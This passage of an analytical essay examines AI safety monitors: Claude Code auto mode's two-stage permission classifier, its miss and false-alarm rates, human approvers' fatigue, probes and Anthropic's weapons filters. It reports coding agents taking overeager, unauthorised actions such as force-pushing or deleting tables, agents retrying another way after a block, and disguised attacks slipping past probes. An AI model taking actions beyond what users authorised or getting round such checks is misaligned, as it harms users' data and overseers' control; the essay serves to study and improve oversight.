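The session continues after the classifier blocks an action. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

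### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 synthetic cases of data being sent where it should not go.

| Check | False positives, ordinary work | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic cases |
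|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is nine actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over several runs.

A second stage that sees only flagged actions can remove flags but not add them, so it cannot reduce misses or increase false positives. Its value depends on how well it chooses which flags to remove. The rates in the table imply that it cleared about 95% of the false alarms, along with 11% of the correct flags on real overeager actions and 4% of those on synthetic ones.

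Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions reaching the classifier are dangerous. This base rate is invented because Anthropic does not publish the true one, but the error rates are those for real actions.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

About one block in 92 is correct with the first stage alone, compared with about one in six with both stages. This improvement requires the model to reason about fewer than 900 of the 10,000 actions.

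The second stage prevents about 809 needless blocks and lets through 1.04 more dangerous actions, so

break-even cost of a miss = 809 / 1.04 ≈ 780 needless blocks

The second stage is worthwhile if one missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. Losing a scratch file probably does, since 780 retries waste a lot of time and computation, but losing a company's customer database certainly does not. The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. It would be about 7,800 needless blocks if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, and about 77 if 100 in 10,000 were.

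Needless blocks also lead to interruptions for the user. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, a session of harmless work would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. Anthropic built auto mode to avoid such interruptions, which would keep happening in long sessions without the second stage.

### Worse judgement or less caution?

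The rise in misses may not be another case of reasoning turning right verdicts into wrong ones, because Anthropic changed two things at once. The second stage reasons instead of answering immediately, and it also lacks the first stage's instruction to err towards blocking. The extra misses could therefore come from less caution rather than a worse ability to tell which actions should be blocked.

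The measure of discrimination used for eyewitnesses roughly separates the two. On the real overeager actions, it is 2.88 for the first stage alone and 3.61 for both stages. If Anthropic had kept only the fast verdict and raised its threshold until false positives fell to 0.4%, the same formula predicts that it would have caught about 59% of the overeager actions, compared with the 83% that the two stages caught together. On this estimate, reasoning improved the check, and the extra misses came from a stricter standard for blocking.

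The estimate assumes that the scores of harmless and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width, but an AI judge's scores often don't. With only 52 dangerous actions, chance could also have widened the gap. Two points aren't enough to determine the rest of the trade-off curve, but Anthropic could measure it by reading the first stage's probability of "yes" and raising the threshold in steps. If the fast verdict still caught more than 83% of dangerous actions at 0.4% false positives, reasoning would have made the check worse. This is possible, since fast verdicts did much better at strict limits in the Apple experiment. Anthropic could then run the second stage with the instruction to err towards blocking to find out how much of the change came from the wording.

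Using one model for both stages might seem pointless. *Agentic Security* (2026), an analysis of AI tools that look for weaknesses in computer systems, works out what a second check adds if the two stages make unrelated mistakes:

recall of both = recall of first × recall of second

false positive rate of both = false positive rate of first × false positive rate of second

It warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same cases, and calls such a pair "one detector with extra latency". That warning is too pessimistic for Claude Code, where the second stage removed 19 of every 20 false alarms despite using the same model and almost the same prompt. But the figures don't show whether the fast check improves the final verdicts or only saves money. To show that, Anthropic would have to report how well the reasoning stage performs when it judges every action.

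A later experiment accidentally showed what can happen when the second stage stops working. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, replaced the classifier's usual model, by then Claude Sonnet 5, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Opus returned refusals to all 197 second-stage requests. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so it blocked every action the first stage had flagged. Misses fell from 10 of 24 unauthorised actions to 1, but on a separate set of 224 authorised actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134. The change of model also affected the first stage, but anyone looking only at misses would have mistaken the second stage's failure for an improvement.

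### Seeing the danger and accepting weak consent

When Anthropic examined the misses, it found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user has agreed to some kind of cleanup but hasn't mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

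The fast first stage could plausibly flag the force-push correctly, only for the second stage's chain of thought to undo that verdict by giving too much weight to a sentence that sounds like permission. The error rates imply that the second stage cleared five or six of the nine overeager actions that got through. But Anthropic does not say whether the consent mistakes were mostly among those five or six, so the first stage may make them too.

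Users often don't say what they are authorising, which is part of the problem. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the scope or risk of the task unclear. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. These rates are far worse than Anthropic's figures for ordinary work, but they don't contradict them, because the test requests were deliberately ambiguous. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier, so no amount of reasoning by the classifier could catch them. Counting those edits raised the miss rate to 81%.

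In November, Yang and colleagues tried the same requests on a newer version of Claude Code and on two rival agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allows it to delete only the user's own. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The researchers then added a statement of what the agent could touch, such as files belonging to a particular person and project, and had the classifier judge the same actions again. Misses fell from 67% to 8%, and needless blocks from 42% to 2%.

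Much of the apparent bad judgement therefore came from missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions by the three agents, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. The improvement is a best case, because the researchers took the statements from the answer key, and a real user might state the limits incompletely or wrongly. The classifier was also inconsistent. It judged the same 24 actions three times on the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

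Clear limits helped the agents as well as the classifiers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

Sometimes a user has consented to a command, but nothing in the request reveals its danger. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases, in which auto mode allowed the commands because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote part of the program's source code, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The proposed remedy first runs each command in an isolated copy and gives the approver a short report of what changed, with a median size of 0.9 kilobytes. The approver took about as long with the report as without it, a median of just over three seconds.

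### Why the classifier does not read the agent's explanations

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about those actions so that the classifier judges them rather than the agent's justifications. Otherwise, the agent might write that a file is safe to delete because it created the file, and the classifier could accept this without evidence.

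*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured how much such explanations can sway a judge. Ten models judged whether answers were correct, first seeing only the answer and then also the chain of thought behind it. The table covers 500 factual questions, of which the answering model, Qwen3-8B, got 23% right. The percentages are calculated from the published results.

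| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted nearly every answer once it had read a fluent explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much less likely to accept wrong answers, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge, even the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

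On easy arithmetic problems, the same gullibility looked like an improvement. Qwen3-8B's agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it could read the reasoning, but only because 94% of the answers were right and it now accepted 99% of them. Accuracy could be misleading for a permission check in the same way, since nearly all actions are harmless.

The judges in these experiments gave verdicts without reasoning first, so the results don't show whether reasoning would help a judge resist. Judging whether a fact is right also differs from judging whether a user allowed something. In Anthropic's own test, which is closer to this case, showing the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its commands lowered its performance on the overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest when all of this and the user's messages were hidden, but it then blocked things that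 users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic's test removed the agent's arguments and the command results together, although they are different kinds of material. Results can be evidence, as when an agent cancels a computing job by its number and only an earlier result may show whose job it is. Yang and colleagues tested this on nine models, using the same procedure for each. When the limits were stated, the models missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations without earlier results and 4% with them. Anthropic leaves the results out because a web page or file may contain text written to mislead the classifier.

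One compromise is to give the classifier selected facts from a reliable source. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several such additions, including whether the code is going to a public or a private location. Apollo Research tested the classifier before and after these changes on synthetic cases designed to get past it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on cases that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic has also put some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, in a category that the classifier should never approve. Even clear consent is not enough for these actions, so weak evidence of consent should make no difference.

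### Compared with people who click "approve"

By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve almost all of them too, and the high rate does not prove carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

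Testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of their low rate, because they approved most of the dangerous commands even early on.

The testers were also a poor backup, catching only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

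The gap is too large to be chance, but the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. A developer might read a command more carefully when it could delete a week of work. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the hardest real cases depend on what the user meant, which the user knows better than any monitor. Anthropic reported no false alarm rate for either side in this study, and it used the result to justify a change to its own product.

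Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have offered more opportunities to do damage.

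An independent survey supports the idea that people pay less attention to actions than to code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative, and people may not describe their own habits accurately.

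New Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it lets users require their own approval for particular steps, such as sending code to a shared server. People may pay more attention to a few such requests than to a long series of routine ones. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action.

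## Where to spend reasoning and human attention

Claude Code's classifier reasons only about actions that its fast verdict would block. Other operators might prefer to reason about every long message, or to send doubtful cases to a person. One rule covers all these choices. A judge should reason about a case when

expected value of errors corrected > expected value of right verdicts spoiled + cost of the reasoning

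Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the simplest version, in which every error costs the same. The best policy passes a case from a cheap classifier to an expensive one when

P(second is right) − P(first is right) > c

where c is the cost of running the second classifier, as a fraction of the cost of one error. If the fast verdict on a doubtful case has a 55% chance of being right and the reasoned verdict has the same chance, reasoning about it wastes money. Nobody knows these probabilities for a single case, but an operator can estimate their average for each kind of case.

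### Counting changes in both directions

The estimate needs a sample of real cases that people have labelled. The operator runs the judge on each case with reasoning on and off, at the thresholds that will apply in use, and counts the verdicts that change. The choice of threshold matters because reasoning usually looked better at 0.5 in the Apple experiment and worse at a 1% false positive rate. For a monitor,

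gain per case = b × M × (caught − lost) + (1 − b) × F × (cleared − added) − cost of reasoning

Here b is the base rate, M the penalty for a miss and F the penalty for a false alarm. "Caught" is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags only with reasoning on, and "lost" is the share that it flags only with reasoning off. "Cleared" is the share of harmless cases where reasoning removes a false alarm, and "added" is the share where it creates one.

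Suppose the online shop's staff label 200 fraudulent and 1,000 harmless messages of each of two kinds, and count these changes when the monitor reasons:

| Kind of message | Fraud caught | Fraud lost | False alarms cleared | False alarms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 4 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Request inside a story | 30 | 6 | 12 | 22 |

A missed fraud costs the shop $50, a false alarm costs $1 and a chain of thought costs one cent. Fraud makes up 1% of direct requests and 1% of stories. If the monitor reasoned about 10,000 direct requests, it would miss three more frauds (−$150), raise about 50 fewer false alarms (+$50) and cost $100 to run, for a net loss of about $200. If it reasoned about 10,000 stories, it would catch twelve more frauds (+$600), raise 99 more false alarms (−$99) and cost $100 to run, for a net gain of about $400. The monitor should therefore reason only about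 the stories.

Comparing accuracy would have led to the opposite choice. On real traffic, reasoning raises accuracy by about half a point on direct requests and lowers it by almost a point on stories, because harmless messages far outnumber fraudulent ones.

Small counts are also unreliable. The standard error of the difference between two such counts is roughly the square root of their sum. The net change for fraudulent stories is 24 with a standard error of 6, which is clearly a gain. For direct fraud it is −6 with a standard error of almost 4, which could be due to chance. But even if the true net change for direct fraud were zero, reasoning would still cost $100 to save $50.

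Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, show how much a small sample can mislead. They studied JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without writing any text, and passed its doubtful cases to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reasoned briefly. To choose the confidence below which a case goes to GPT-6, they ran both judges on about 100 labelled cases. Each case scored +1 if only the combined system was right, −1 if only GPT-6 alone was right, and 0 otherwise. Choosing the cheapest setting whose average loss was within two points left a risk of about 45% that the true loss was larger. A stricter rule cut the risk to about 5%:

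average − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

The stricter rule sends more cases to GPT-6, so the operator pays for the small sample with extra reasoning.

A sample that mixes different kinds of cases can hide a loss of accuracy on one kind. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, Li and colleagues used 96 pairs to choose a single setting, and only 32 of those pairs came from the harder benchmark. On new pairs, the combined system was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 alone on the easier benchmark and 4.8 points less accurate on the harder one.

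The human labels used to assess AI judges need checking too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that merging several people's ratings into one label often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people on cases where the raters disagreed. It is safer to keep the individual ratings and report the disputed cases separately.

### Signals for sending a case on

The cheapest way to find cases where a stronger judge may help is to look for low confidence in a fast judge's scores. When the fast judge, JEV, had a confidence of at least 0.9, it was about as accurate as GPT-6 (94.7% vs. 94.4%). Below 0.9, GPT-6 was more accurate (75.0% vs. 67.7%). With the cut-off fixed in advance at 0.9, the combined system sent 31% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. It was right on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. JEV and GPT-6 are different models, so these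 results don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The signal fails when something misleads the fast judge without lowering its confidence. JEV got 1.5% of its confident verdicts wrong when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, but 7.9% when the worse answer was. On general answers with no reference text, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. GPT-5.4 was barely better than chance on those answers, so passing them to it would have achieved little. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify similar weak points: a second model that is good at only some cases, noisy labels, and new cases that differ from the training data.

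Routing cases by kind can catch some of these confident errors. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and whether a passage supports an answer, but trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. An operator could therefore send every logic puzzle to the stronger judge, regardless of JEV's score. The two questions about stable cues and tested practice help identify the kinds of case where JEV is weak in advance, and RACER learns them from examples. But routing by kind is coarse, because it treats obvious and subtle cases of the same kind alike.

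When the stakes are high, correcting a wrong verdict does more good, and overturning a right one does more harm. That justifies spending more on a better second check, but not using one that makes verdicts worse. If the shop's fraud checker misses more fraud with reasoning than without it, the shop shouldn't use reasoning on large payments just because they are large. A person or a different model may be a better second check for those payments.

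*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes a rule for software agents that ask for access to tools. A request goes to a human security officer if either its risk score or the model's uncertainty exceeds a limit. Letting high risk alone trigger review is sensible because a confident model can still be wrong about a dangerous request. The uncertainty estimate is the weak part, because the model produces it by reflecting on the request, and stated confidence was a poor score in the Apple experiment.

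Checking where two judges disagree requires two verdicts on every case and cannot reveal errors that both make. On the 2,332 items where JEV was completely confident, JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two. Both were right on 97.8%, so they shared about 50 errors, although some of these probably came from wrong labels.

A version that takes less compute is to show one judge the two answers in both orders and check whether its verdict changes. This added little for JEV, because 92 of its 95 reversals were on pairs where its confidence was already below 0.9. About half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals came at a confidence of 0.9 or more, so swapping the answers revealed verdicts that were unreliable despite high confidence scores.

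### Probes as a first check

A first check has to use little compute because it runs on everything. An activation probe, like those in the earlier experiments, uses the least because it reads hidden states that the chatbot has already computed.

A simple linear probe scores one hidden state, but the model computes one for every token, at each of its many layers. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, got the best results from a probe that learns two sets of weights:

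score = σ(Σ aₜ × (v · hₜ)), with aₜ proportional to exp(q · hₜ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t. The weights v measure how strongly that token suggests high stakes, and the weights q set how much it counts towards the total. In one request, the word "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave most weight to "research" and "purposes" and classed the request as low-stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probe on invented requests, using the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80. It detects conversations where a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, so it measures stakes rather than bad intent. It performed about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model, which answered without reasoning.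 Neither is accurate enough to use alone, but many more false alarms are acceptable in a first check if they only trigger a second one.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with scores nearest the median to a language model and averaged its score with the original one. This often performed as well as the language model alone, at a half to a third of the cost. But half the cases in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. If only 1% of cases were high-stakes, the median case would be an ordinary harmless one, and the same rule would probably send the wrong cases to the language model.

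In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instead used two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to a Gemini model to judge. To set a probe's threshold, the Google DeepMind researchers gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5, which correspond to (1 − b) × F and b × M in the formula above. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, these weights would treat one missed attack as being as bad as about 100 false alarms.

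A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model raised the error again, as the general rule predicts when the second check introduces more error than it removes. The margins of error were wide, so exactly how many cases to send is uncertain.

The probes were weaker against disguised attacks. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the researchers' chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. A simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Using the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens instead cut the miss rate to 3%.

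### The cost of Anthropic's weapons filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions of Anthropic's filters for blocking requests for help with weapons. The "exchange" version reads the chatbot's reply together with the user's request, which makes coded language easier to spot.

| System | Computation, previous version = 100 | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Refusals, real traffic |
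|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The third system sent about 10% of traffic to its larger classifier and used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient large classifier accounted for a factor of three, so the two-stage design and other changes together accounted for less than a factor of two. The small classifier still processed all traffic and used 77% of the remaining compute. Replacing it with a probe eliminated most of the small classifier's share.

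In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores determines the verdict. The system refuses only 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage lets through about 99% of what the probe sends it. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation in total, compared with 23.7% for the first filters.

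The evidence that the newer system uses less compute is stronger than the evidence that it protects better. The breach rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious breaches, too few to rank the last three systems. Anthropic also reports 87% fewer refusals than with its original filters, but the table shows a much smaller drop from the previous version, and the design without a probe refused less often. The results support screening with little compute, but they don't show whether a second stage should reason, because the second stage here is a classifier that scores text as the chatbot writes it.

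### Looking at what nobody flagged

A second stage that reviews only flagged cases, like the one in Claude Code, can't catch what the first stage missed, and the flags don't show what was missed. In the earlier example, the shop's monitor missed 20 frauds in 10,000 messages at first and 90 after fraudsters rewrote their messages, but staff saw only that fewer messages were being flagged.

The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged cases. A sample of 500 unflagged messages would contain one fraud on average before the rewriting and four or five after it. If the monitor had failed this badly, only about one such sample in a hundred would contain no fraud.

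Detecting rare harms takes larger samples. When reviewers find nothing in n random cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If they find no fraud in a random sample of 500 unflagged messages, the limit is 0.6%, or about 59 missed frauds among the roughly 9,800 unflagged messages.

Operators can make the sample more efficient by reviewing more of the cases just below the threshold, as long as every case could be selected. If reviewers read one in ten of the borderline messages and one in fifty of the rest, each fraud they find counts as ten or fifty in the estimate, respectively. Some low-scoring cases must stay in the sample because a successfully disguised fraud gets a low score. The reviewer should be a person or a different kind of model, since the original judge would tend to repeat its mistakes. The same sample also provides the missed cases that a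 later version needs for training.

### A written reason that someone can check

Besides any effect on accuracy, reasoning can help people challenge and check a monitor's decisions. If the shop blocks a customer's message and gives a reason, the customer can reply that the card number was their own. Staff can check the reason against the message, and a manager can see if the monitor keeps misapplying the same rule. They couldn't do this with only a score of 0.93. In some settings, a right to appeal may be worth a small loss of accuracy, and the operator can include that value in the general rule.

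The usual objection is that the rationale may not describe how the judge reached its verdict, especially if it wrote the rationale afterwards. *Judge AI* (2026), a study of language models deciding a legal case, raises the same doubt about whether AI judges can be trusted to explain their decisions. This matters a great deal to someone trying to repair the judge but less to the customer, because a reason can justify a block even if it did not cause it. For example, if the message asks for other people's card numbers and the rules forbid that, the block is correct.

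A persuasive rationale can mislead the person checking it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. The fact-checker wrote its reasoning before its verdict, so putting the reasoning first does not protect the reader from being misled.

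People did better with only the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did not fall when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). A monitor could likewise show a reviewer the exact sentence or command that led to a flag, and hold back its argument until the reviewer has formed a view. For cases that nobody will review, a fast verdict is enough, and the judge can write a rationale later if someone appeals.

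### Cases for people

Human review should be used selectively, like extra reasoning, because people also overturn correct verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, sending all 1,918 sentences to several people and taking a majority vote would have lowered accuracy from the fact-checker's 87.7% to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the quotations raised it to 91.3%.

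The fact-checker's confidence was the share of its runs that gave the same rating. This was a good signal, but it took as many as 50 runs to compute. The researchers also used the same sentences to choose the cut-off and to measure the gain, which probably inflated the measured gain slightly.

The best arrangement changed as people gained practice. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

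People should therefore review appeals, rare irreversible decisions, and the doubtful cases on which tests show that they outperform the judge. They are a poor choice for approving long runs of routine actions, as shown by the testers who let most dangerous commands through. People also need to label the random samples and the test set used for every estimate in this section. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends checking the reviewers too, by adding cases with agreed answers to their normal queue without telling them. When a reviewer and the judge disagree, the paper treats the judge, the label and the written rule as equally open to correction.
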